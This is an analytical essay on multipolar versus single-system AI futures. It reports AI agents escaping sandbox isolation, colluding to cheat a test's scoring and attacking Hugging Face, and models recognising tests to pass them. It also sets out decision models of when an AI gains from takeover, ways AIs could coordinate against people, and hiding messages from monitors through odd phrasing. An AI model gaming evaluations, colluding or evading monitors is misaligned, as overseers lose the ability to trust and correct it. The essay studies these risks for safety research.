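The systems would first need a common interest in taking control away from people. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when a single AI would have such an interest. In his model, the AI earns a reward r in each period, and people have a probability p of shutting it down in each period. The AI values a reward in the next period at γ times the same reward now. It can pay a one-time cost C to take control, which always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown. The values of its two options are:

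staying under control = r ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

taking control = γr ÷ (1 − γ) − C

Suppose an AI's reward per period (r) is 1, its discount factor (γ) is 0.99 and its chance of being shut down each period (p) is 1%. Staying under control is worth about 50, and taking control is worth 99 minus the cost, so the AI gains from a takeover if the cost is less than about 49 periods' reward. If γ is only 0.9, staying under control is worth 9.2 and taking control is worth at most 9. In this model, a short-sighted AI has no reason to rebel, and neither does one that people will never shut down.

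Saklakov leaves open whether two misaligned AIs would cooperate against people or compete with each other. A small change to his model shows what the answer might depend on. Suppose people currently keep the AIs from attacking one another, and after a takeover an AI's former allies have a 1% chance of destroying it in each period. With γ at 0.99, taking control is now worth only about 49 minus the cost, slightly less than staying under control. The AI gains from a joint takeover only if its former allies are less of a threat to it than people were.

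The AIs would therefore need good reasons to trust one another, and inspecting code may not provide them. Today's models consist of billions of numbers that even their developers can't fully interpret. Reading a rival's code also wouldn't reveal whether the rival had a backup copy elsewhere, ready to break the agreement later. Ruthenis assumes that superintelligences will have learned to specify their own goals precisely, which seems plausible, but less capable systems could be dangerous long before then.

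His argument about similar reasoning works best for systems that are nearly identical. Two AIs can reason in exactly the same way and still choose differently because they have different information or different amounts of power. An AI that expects to be the weakest member of the alliance after a takeover has a reason to warn people, while the strongest member doesn't.

Whether an AI gains by reporting a plot also depends on the reward people offer. Suppose two AIs can each join a plot or report it. If both join, each gets 50 points. If both report, each gets 10. If only one reports, it gets 20 and the other gets nothing. An AI should join if it thinks the chance that the other will make the same choice is above one in three. If people raise the lone informer's reward from 20 to 60, that chance must be above 60%. The larger reward doesn't rule out a plot, but each AI needs to be much surer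 that the other will choose as it does.

Larger plots are more fragile because any member can expose them. If each of twenty AIs in a plot has a 95% chance of staying silent regardless of what the others do, each faces only a 38% chance that the other nineteen will all stay silent. This calculation doesn't apply to twenty copies of one model, because they might all stay silent or all talk.

The hardest problem is that people may not have enough to offer an informer. Ruthenis points out that a small reward today is trivial compared with a share of the galaxy. If an AI always wants more resources, it may prefer even a small chance of a twentieth of everything to any reward people could offer. An AI with modest goals would take the certain reward. People would also have to convince the informer that they wouldn't shut it down once they knew what it wanted. A history of keeping promises to AI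 systems would make this easier to believe.

Finally, the plotters need a way to agree on when to act. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman says that using AIs to police other AIs could fail if they all attempt a takeover at once, leaving none to interrupt the others. Ruthenis suggests that the AIs could hide messages in slightly odd phrasing or programming habits that people wouldn't notice. Developers could have another system reword every message before passing it on, which would destroy a code based on word choice but not one based on the message's content.

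### Would some of the systems take people's side?

A reader's reply to Ruthenis, *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, argues that he ignores the stronger argument for optimism. AIs that partly share human values might form a coalition around humanity's interests because they have those values in common, whereas misaligned AIs have little in common with one another. The misaligned AIs would then form their own coalition in response. The reply compares the two coalitions to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

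This changes Ruthenis's starting assumption, that no AI cares about people at all, more than it refutes his reasoning. If some AIs do care, they can represent people in negotiations that people couldn't follow themselves. The result would then depend on which coalition was stronger, which again raises the question of how many aligned systems are enough. The historical comparison is also less comforting than it sounds, because most of the people who died in that war were civilians, even though the Allies won.

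*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* offers a different reason for optimism, arguing from evolutionary biology and game theory that powerful agents often settle into arrangements in which neither side conquers or exterminates the other. This seems right when each side can hurt the other or has something the other needs. Such an arrangement would protect people only while they could hurt the AI systems or had something the systems needed.

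### Why well-informed systems might still fight

Fighting is usually wasteful, so very intelligent systems may seem likely to avoid it. Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a fight, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Each can therefore expect 40 from a fight but would get 50 from an equal split, so both would prefer to split the resources. Conflicting goals alone wouldn't explain a war between them, because something must also stop them from making a deal.

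One obstacle is private information. If each AI believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each will expect 60 from a fight and refuse to accept less, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. They could compare their evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Proving its strength can also weaken an AI, because demonstrating a new cyber weapon, for example, would show its rival which flaw to fix.

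Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of someone who mistakes a serious nuclear threat for a bluff. His paper *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* discusses why such mistakes can be hard to correct, because sometimes several theories about another agent fit everything it has done so far. A rival that has backed down in ten small disputes might always back down, or it might be saving its strength for something it really cares about. The difference appears only when the stakes are high.

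Another obstacle is that an AI may be unable to commit itself to a deal. Suppose the two AIs are equally strong today, but by next year one will have a 90% chance of winning a fight. It promises to keep dividing everything equally. Next year, though, its rival would expect nothing from a fight (a 10% chance of winning 100, minus the 10 it would lose by fighting), so the stronger AI could break the promise and demand almost everything. The rival does better to attack now, when it can expect 40. Rapid AI progress makes this problem worse because it can change the balance of power within months.

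A binding agreement would prevent this war, and AIs that could verify each other's code might be able to make one. But largely the same abilities would also let them make a binding agreement to collude against people.

Conflict can also start because two developers gave their systems different ideas of a fair deal. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats each developer's choice of agent as a move in a game. Ideally, the agents would produce a result that all the developers considered fair, and no developer would want to replace its agent, given the others' choices. But many combinations of agents can be stable in this way.

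Suppose two companies' agents have to share 100 units of electricity during a shortage. One agent insists on an equal split, while the other insists on dividing the electricity in proportion to what each company paid for the power lines, which would give its own company 70 units. Either rule would work if both agents followed it, but together the agents demand 120 units. Both have their facts right, and both have reason to hold firm, since an agent that always gave way would invite others to exploit it. The agents may also start with different assumptions about each other and draw opposite conclusions from the same behaviour. Developers could prevent some of these conflicts by agreeing on bargaining rules before releasing their agents, but agreement is harder to reach when there are more companies.

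In the standard theory of war, two well-informed states that can keep their promises always have some deal they both prefer to fighting. Gallop (2016) finds in *More dangerous than dyads* that with three participants, war can be an equilibrium even if all of them are well informed and can keep their promises.

A third party can upset a deal. For example, if three AIs share 100 units equally, and any two can defeat the third in a fight that destroys 10 units, two of them could attack and end up with 45 each instead of 33. Changing the shares doesn't help, because some pair will always have 67 or less between them and could get 90 by attacking. Peace is stable here only if an attack would destroy at least a third of what they are fighting over, or if the AIs can bind themselves not to gang up. This argument against having several powerful systems doesn't apply when there are only two.

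### People in the middle

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that humanity could become a civilian casualty of war between AIs. This could happen even if no AI wanted to harm people. AIs fighting over computing power would have reasons to attack data centres, power stations and communication networks, and hospitals and water pumps use the same electricity. If the AIs didn't care about people, they would ignore human deaths when deciding whether to fight, so they would go to war more readily than people would want.

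An AI that does care about people would try harder to avoid a war, but a ruthless rival could exploit this. The rival could threaten a city, forcing the caring AI to choose between giving up resources and letting people die. If the caring AI always gave in, it would encourage more threats. People might therefore want their AI to refuse some demands, even though a refusal could get them killed.

People wouldn't necessarily be on the same side either, and AIs may be better at exploiting divisions among people than people are at setting AIs against each other. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's warning that an AI resisting human control could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between people. If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could make it hard for the public to tell whether the danger came from the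 AI, the government or a technology company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is direct evidence that AI agents can coordinate even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, with each agent in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on 7 to 13 July, when about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board joined the attack.

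According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it. The investigators thought the agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, mainly to understand how the scoring worked. The attack therefore seems to have been a means of getting better test results.

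About 500 of the agents on the board didn't join the attack. One of them recognised that another agent was acting maliciously and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. But nothing the other agents did alerted OpenAI in time. The company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

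This is evidence against the idea that AI systems will report one another unprompted. It is weaker evidence about Karnofsky's proposal, because OpenAI had set these agents a hacking test and hadn't trained them as auditors. An agent in such a test normally loses nothing by sharing a way to cheat, because another agent's high score doesn't count against it. If only the best agent could succeed, or if agents earned points for exposing cheats, they would have had less reason to help one another.

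The attack is also only a partial test of Drexler's approach. The agents were supposed to have no contact but found a way to communicate, so developers can't assume that isolation will hold just because they designed it in. But the agents came from the same developer and had the same kind of task, while Drexler would use systems with different training and different roles. A few independent auditors outside the group might have noticed the message board.

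Most importantly, the agents all came from one developer, so the attack shows coordination among closely related systems, not rivals. Related agents may reach the same decision for the same reasons, without needing to trust each other or negotiate. If Ruthenis is right about similar reasoning, copies of one model should cooperate long before an OpenAI model cooperates with a Google one. The attack fits that prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that agents with the same task found it useful to share their work.

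The investigation couldn't settle everything. OpenAI controlled the investigators' access and redacted parts of the report, though the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. One commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks fuller investigations should establish, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. If training caused it, other developers with similar training methods may have the same problem.

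### How close was it to a takeover attempt?

Christiano gave his interpretation in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He said there was a high risk within three years of an AI takeover, in which AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and no person or government could stop them. He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

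The introduction published with the lectures says that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents eventually took over the computers running their own test. The main differences were that they didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Christiano's explanation begins with training, which rewards high scores and so teaches some models to cheat. When developers punish the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

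A more capable system might realise that the surest way to get a high score is to control the grading, and that people will try to take this control back. It would have a reason to resist them, even if it hated no one and had no ambitious plan at the start. Systems from rival developers could have the same reason. They might even cooperate easily, because one system's perfect score doesn't prevent another from getting one. They would be more likely to fight over the computers and electricity needed to protect those scores.

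Christiano thinks humanity could find it hard to recover from an incident like this involving a much more powerful model. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees but suspects that many people don't, and he lists several milder endings. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, it might decide that a takeover was too risky, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it.

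A sceptic can fairly say that the July attack lacked the steps that matter most. The agents spent days trying to cheat on a test, and the investigators reported no sign that they wanted lasting power. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano himself called the harm from this and similar events "very small-scale", though he warned that more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks might do irreversible harm.

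Christiano's probabilities are also personal judgements, as he says. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In the November podcast, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. The attack happened before both estimates, so it can't explain the increase. He attributes his recent change of mind to how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and to signs that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed.

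The attack makes it much harder to argue that agents won't coordinate without permission. It is weaker evidence that they would go on to seek power, and it can't show whether a rival's agents would have joined in or raised the alarm.

Researchers could test that last question by giving a model evidence that somebody is cheating and an easy way to report it, then varying the suspect: a copy of the same model, another model from the same developer, a rival developer's model, or a person. If the model protected only its own copies, companies could still use rivals' systems as auditors. If it readily reported people but protected every kind of AI, an alliance of the kind Ruthenis describes would look more plausible. Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes, which suggests that similarity might matter more than the developer's name, though marking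 an answer generously is very different from covering up an attack.

The test would have to look like ordinary work, because models can recognise some tests and change their behaviour. It would also need to vary the reward for reporting, since a model that reports a rival for a large reward might stay silent for a small one. Developers may need the results soon. Christiano told BetaKit that large parts of AI development will become extremely hard for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI systems to review one another.

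## Would a single dominant AI system be safer?

The dangers of having many AI systems are a reason to prefer a single dominant one only if that system would be less dangerous. Its developer might have cut corners to come first, so the comparison is unfair if it assumes a careful developer with plenty of time.

### What one system would avoid

A developer whose system could overrule all the others would no longer have to race. It could test its next model for a year without losing customers to a rival, so it could accept a much higher alignment tax. Safety researchers could concentrate on one system, and a government would have only one company to inspect. Bluffs and broken promises between equally powerful AIs couldn't start a war, because the system would have no equals. The trap on the fishing lake would also disappear, because a single manager would run all ten fleets.

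A dominant system's biggest advantage is probably that it could stop other people's dangerous projects. If somebody discovered a weapon as destructive and easy to make as the nuclear bombs in Bostrom's thought experiment, the dominant system could search for it everywhere, whereas a dozen rival powers might each refuse to let the others search their territory.

A weaker kind of dominance might be enough. In the July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writes that if more computing power reliably produced more intelligence, good actors with far more computing power than bad ones could defend themselves against many kinds of attack. They would have to use that power wisely, but none would need to rule the others.

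All these advantages depend on the dominant system working as intended. If it had bad goals, it could use the same power to stop anyone from correcting it.

### What if the one system has a flaw?

A hospital that discovers a dangerous flaw in its AI system can switch to another company's if competing systems exist. If one system dominates, the hospital has no alternative, and the people trying to fix the flaw may depend on the flawed system for help.

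Copies of the system could still check one another. Barak thinks this works for current models because their failures are usually related to the task. A model might cheat on a programming job, but it doesn't pretend to do the job while secretly pursuing an unrelated plan. If so, a second copy assigned to look for cheating shares no hidden plan with the first. The attack on Hugging Face the same month doesn't refute this, because none of the agents had the job of catching the others. But Barak accepts that scheming could emerge as models become more capable, and then extra copies would be useless if they all colluded. A unipolar world would have no unrelated system to check them.

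A single system could also follow its instructions perfectly and still cooperate poorly with people. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers train AI as if it were alone in the world. A model learns from a fixed collection of text, and developers score it on tests that don't react to it. But people change their behaviour in response to the model once they start using it, so the world no longer matches the one it learned about.

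The standard mathematical description of a learning agent gives a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a), that the world moves from state s to state s′ after action a. Trivedi and colleagues replace P with P_π, which depends on π, the agent's whole rule for choosing actions, because other people can see that rule and adapt to it. Suppose a tax office's AI finds that people who cheat often report round numbers, and it audits everyone who reports them. The more heavily it relies on this pattern, the sooner cheats will stop using round numbers, leaving it to audit mostly honest people.

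One of the paper's examples seems to favour a single dominant system. Rival booking systems reserve restaurant tables they may not need, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, until diners can't get a table in restaurants that are half empty. A single booking system would have no reason to reserve spare tables. But Trivedi and colleagues expect people and institutions to adapt to AI too, and that would still happen with only one system. In another example, senior radiologists who get used to working with AI lose some of their unaided skill and catch fewer of the errors the AI misses. The AI then learns from doctors' approval of its suggestions. If every hospital used the same system, there would be no differently trained AI to catch the shared mistakes.

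The argument is about how developers train AI, so it applies to many systems as much as to one. It is also less convincing for a superintelligence that could predict how people would respond to it. Trivedi and colleagues' extreme case is a system that can predict everything except the response to its own release, and it isn't obvious why a superintelligence would be unable to predict only that. Still, a system that predicted people's reactions perfectly might use that knowledge to get around people instead of cooperating with them. A dominant system could do that without risking losing its users to a competitor.

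### Who would control it?

If the dominant system is perfectly obedient, whoever gives it orders has power over everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can stop it if enough of them refuse. AI systems could do their jobs without refusing. A head of state might openly make military AI loyal to him personally, or a company's executives might build a secret loyalty into its AI systems that inspectors fail to find. A group with exclusive access to the best systems could also use them to plan the coup and hack anyone who might resist.

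Barak has a similar worry about AI tax officials that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when a government told them to go after its opponents. He thinks training AI to refuse such orders would fail. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, but a model in a secure facility has only the information its users give it, so it may not be able to tell a routine investigation from a coup. He also wouldn't want an AI to be free to leak classified documents on its own moral judgement, because nobody elected it.

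Barak would rather give strong AI to those who oversee the government, including courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens. An AI monitor can read far more documents than a person. Its memory could be erased afterwards, so governments could also show it secrets they would never show a human watchdog.

This remedy seems much better suited to a world with several developers. If a single system dominated, the president and the court would use the same AI, so a secret loyalty in the president's AI would probably be in the court's too. Whoever controlled the system could also cut off the court's access.

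A human power grab could also turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with the whole operation and couldn't easily use people to supervise it. If this is right, people who want a single system because they fear misalignment should also worry about its owner's ambitions, even if they don't mind who rules.

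Having many systems doesn't guarantee freedom either. Ten countries could each have one AI system and one dictator. The ten dictators might keep one another from ruling the world, but each country's citizens would still have no protection from their own dictator. Protecting people from their own government also requires more than one AI system within each country.

### Naam's case for plural AI

In *Plural AI*, the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that concentrated power is the greatest danger from AI, and that the world would be safer if billions of people had access to many different models. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing family stories about a government that routinely lied.

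In another essay, Naam describes the alternative, a single dominant AI system, as a superintelligence built by "the most trustworthy people, who also happened to get there first". This criticism is fair because winning a race doesn't make a developer trustworthy, and the least careful developer may have the best chance of winning.

Naam argues that having many models would help because defenders could use them to secure their own systems, developers could use each other's models to check their own, and competition would make a monopoly less likely. He expects hacking to get worse at first, because attackers adopt new tools quickly, but thinks software will eventually favour defenders. Barak agrees about software. He expects AI to make it cheap to fix bugs and to give even a small charity the equivalent of a security team that works all night. But he is less sure about biological weapons,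 and wider access to models doesn't automatically provide vaccines or better masks.

Naam compares AI with the printing press and the internet rather than nuclear weapons. In 1501, Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and concluded that the presses had to be kept under full control. Naam thinks the pope was really protecting his own institution, and that people who want to restrict AI could end up doing the same. A commenter on Naam's other essay preferred the comparison with weapons and asked readers to imagine a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

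Naam argues that the burden of proof is on those who think AI is too dangerous to share. He says the fear of tyranny is based on more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI is based largely on thought experiments. But history is a biased sample, because people can only write the history of technologies they survived. The evidence is also no longer purely hypothetical, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were acting outside their instructions, although the harm was small.

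Naam said he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk. Christiano presumably thinks the world is getting close to that point, given his estimates of the risk. So they disagree largely about how dangerous individual models are, and evidence could settle that question.

But even if Naam's condition were met, a single dominant system wouldn't necessarily be safer, because it could also cause extinction by itself. His condition is a better argument for letting very few people build models with that capability, or for building none until developers know how to align them.

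### The road to a single leader

A unipolar world could be safer than a multipolar one and still not be worth aiming for, because the attempt to create it might start a war. A country that expects a rival to gain permanent control over it has a strong reason to act first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. They might hack its training runs or, if that failed, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It criticises the idea of an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first, because China would be unlikely to let the project proceed unopposed.

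If every government expects a bid for AI dominance to be sabotaged, none has much reason to try. To keep this arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to talk to one another and learn to distinguish such a bid from an ordinary commercial service. They also suggest building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. A country that launches a nuclear attack can expect its victim to fire back. Under MAIM, rivals have to punish a country before its project succeeds, because superintelligence might let it prevent the punishment. That gives the country a reason to hide the project and finish quickly. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium and makes dangerous miscalculations more likely.

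Hiding may also be fairly easy. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that satellites can see data centres but not better algorithms. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though the US had been watching China's AI industry for years. Spies could also miss progress that comes too quickly or is spread across too many laboratories. The spying itself could make things worse, because a spy who can monitor a rival's research can usually steal it too.

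False alarms could be just as dangerous as missed threats. Suppose 5 of a country's 100 large AI projects are secret bids for dominance. A rival's spies identify 90% of the real bids but also flag 10% of the harmless projects. On average, they will flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of their alarms will be false. Each country also knows that the other may be about to act on such an alarm. According to AI Frontiers, this could lead both to attack early for fear that the other will strike first.

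Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats less dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that states would be tempted to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone had named the strategy. If so, the critics' objections also count against trying to dominate, because a bid for dominance is more likely to end in an attack if deterrence is unstable.

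In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that mutual sabotage is practical. A government that agreed might feel safer bidding for dominance, but its rivals might not accept defeat. If they couldn't stop the project by hacking, they might consider using missiles instead.

A government could also start such a race without wanting to rule the world. In a scenario Barak describes, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in a serious attack. The US government panics and restricts new models to use within the laboratories and for national security. Rumours spread about what these secret systems can do, so China stops publishing its models and starts its own intensive secret project. Eventually, one side thinks it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike. Each step towards tighter control makes sense to the people who take it,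 but the result is much more dangerous than the open competition it replaced.

### Would many systems stay many?

Even if people choose a multipolar world, it may not last. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built the lag-attack-defence model to work out when the first powerful AI could eliminate its rivals. They define an "attack" as anything that permanently disempowers a rival that hasn't prepared a defence.

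The model has two AIs, and the second begins its takeoff some time after the first. This delay is the lag. Takeoff lasts equally long for both. When it ends, the first AI needs a certain time to plan and carry out an attack, and the second needs a certain time to prepare its defence. The attack therefore comes after:

takeoff time + attack time

The defence is ready after:

lag + takeoff time + defence time

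Takeoff time appears in both, so it cancels out. The first AI wins if:

attack time < lag + defence time

For example, suppose an attack takes 10 days and a rival needs 5 days to prepare. A rival 3 days behind will be ready on day 8 and survive, but one 7 days behind won't be ready until day 12, which is too late. In this simple model, contrary to Bostrom's view, the length and shape of takeoff matter only through their effect on the attack time, the preparation time and the rival's lag.

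Nobody knows what those times will be, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model each one as a normal distribution, or bell curve. The table shows their two examples, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Average lag + defence − attack | Chance that one system wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 | almost 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 | 0.003 |

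The first AI wins when the quantity in the fourth column is above zero. In the second example, that quantity has an average of −12 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4. To win, the first AI would need a result about 2.75 standard deviations above the average, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

This probability is so low partly because the example assumes that people can predict the times very accurately. If the averages stayed the same but the standard deviations for lag and attack time were 10 instead of 3, the chance that one system wins would rise to about 20%.

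Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give a rougher method that only requires guesses about which of the three times is longest. The first AI always wins if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months, with attacks and defences that take days, might give those cases a combined probability of 92%. The first AI's chance of winning would then be at least 92%, because it could also win in some of the remaining cases.

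The small gaps between today's leading developers make it likelier that more than one system survives, but perhaps not many more. OpenAI and Anthropic were about a week apart in June 2026, and the best Chinese developers were about seven months behind. Suppose their AIs took off with the same gaps between them, the first AI needed 30 days to attack the others, and each of the others needed 3 days to prepare a defence. The AI that was a week behind would be ready 10 days after the first took off, so it would survive. The Chinese systems would be ready after about 213 days, which is too late. That would leave two powerful AIs, both American. The real gaps could be longer, though, because of unreleased models and AI that speeds up research.

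A small gap between developers protects nobody if attacking is faster than defending. If an attack takes 3 days and a defence takes 30, the first AI wins even if its rival is only an hour behind. The gap matters only when defence is faster, so better defences could do more than closer competition to keep the world multipolar. Automatic tools that find and fix security flaws would shorten the defence time and also make it harder for a misaligned AI to attack people.

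The simple model assumes that the first AI attacks whenever it can. In a later version, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let each AI weigh the possible gains against the risks. Suppose the first AI values a successful attack at 100, a failed attack at 30 and not attacking at 40. It will attack if it thinks the chance of success is above 14%. If retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to −50, that chance must be above 60%.

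Extra rivals also discourage attacks, because an AI that wants to rule alone has to defeat them all. If it had an independent 80% chance of defeating each of five rivals, it would defeat all five only 33% of the time. The AI might also be unsure whether it was first. If a stronger rival were already preparing to attack, the AI would do better to spend its time on defence than on an attack of its own. Secrecy about capabilities, which makes MAIM so unstable, could therefore discourage attacks in this model.

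The two results differ partly because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs can't make deals. They defend this by arguing that the first AI could take whatever its rival conceded and then attack anyway. But if trade between them were valuable enough, the first AI might keep its promises, and more systems would survive. They also allow only one round of attack and give every AI the same speed. If safety measures slow an aligned AI down, it may need longer to prepare than a ruthless rival that starts at the same time.

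The model's AIs are also free to pursue their own goals, whereas today's developers can switch their systems off and governments could punish a company that attacked its competitors. The model is therefore a better guide to what might happen after people lose control of several systems than to how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will behave towards each other next year.

### Between one system and many

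An international project could build a single system that many countries control. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention such a consortium, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or the Baruch Plan. The US proposed that plan in 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

A joint project would give its members less reason to sabotage it, because each would share the benefits and have its own engineers inside. No single president or chief executive could order the system to seize power. But a flaw that all the engineers missed would affect every member, because they would still share one system. Countries would also have to trust one another not to copy the model and continue developing it in secret. Voting would be difficult too, because giving every member a veto might leave the project unable to respond to an emergency, while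 majority rule could let one bloc use the system against the others.

Another option is to keep several national projects but govern them more formally. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes extending MAIM with ideas from earlier proposals for centralised international control. Any such plan needs a way to observe secret research, and inspectors admitted by agreement would be more likely to succeed than spies.

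A third possibility is to have a few developers under close supervision. This would provide much of the protection Naam wants. He says competition between several companies with closed models is already far less risky than a single laboratory, though he thinks open-weight models reduce the danger of monopoly further.

The first few developers may well add most of the protection against tyranny. Suppose each developer has an independent 10% chance of trying to seize power, and any honest rival could stop it. A lone developer would succeed 10% of the time. With three developers, all three would have to be dishonest, which has a 0.1% chance, so a fourth would add very little safety. The risk of misuse, however, grows with the number of people who have access. If each person with unrestricted access to a powerful model had a 0.1% chance of using it to start a pandemic, three people would create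 a risk of about 0.3%, and a thousand would create a risk of about 63%.

These numbers are invented, and three developers in the same country might all obey the same government. But they show why somebody could reasonably oppose both a single dominant system and the unrestricted release of every model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar outcome but doubt that more AGI projects would make people safer overall. More projects make it less likely that everyone will agree not to build dangerous AGI, and harder to detect systems that might disempower people. If the systems differ greatly, developers may also be unable to align them all with the same method.

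The main difficulty is deciding who gets to be one of the few. Barak compares a pause in AI development with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entrenched the countries that had already tested a bomb. He thinks that trade-off was worthwhile for nuclear weapons but is less clearly so for AI, which has far more peaceful uses. He prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. His employer is one of the companies that a broader pause might entrench. A supervised group could avoid some of this by admitting new developers that pass the same inspections and by giving the public access to its models without publishing the parameters.

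## What can interpretability show about a model today?

Before admitting a new developer to a supervised group, inspectors would need to know whether the developer's systems are aligned. They could test how each system behaves, but a deceptive system would behave well whenever it recognised a test. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares such tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which might be informative but wouldn't be reliable.

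Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned. Aligned models always pass the tests, and misaligned ones pass 95% of the time because they usually recognise the tests. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 19%. If a separate check of the model's internal activity caught half of the misaligned models that passed, with no false alarms, passing both would lower the chance to about 11%.

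When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers hope that faking these computations would be much harder for a model than writing misleading text.

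### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can check this text for signs of cheating. Reading it isn't interpretability, because the text is part of the model's output and can leave out the calculations that determined the answer. For example, a model may be able to detect that a user is gullible without writing this down.

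Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team, still thinks reading this text is an easier way to catch dangerous models than interpretability. He argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down some of its steps, much as most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. Researchers can also edit the text so that the model proceeds as if it had already ruled out being in a test.

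But Nanda told 80,000 Hours that models have learned somebody is probably reading their reasoning. A commenter on his essay expects that the most dangerous future models may reason in a form people can't read. OpenAI reports that written reasoning became less dependable with GPT-6 Astra.

### How researchers look inside

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. It uses the list from the last layer to score every possible next token. Researchers can record every number at every layer, but the numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

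A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from these numbers. To build one, researchers might collect a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones, record the model's activity on each, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. Probes take little compute, but researchers have to know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. A probe can also end up separating the groups by something irrelevant, such as a difference in punctuation.

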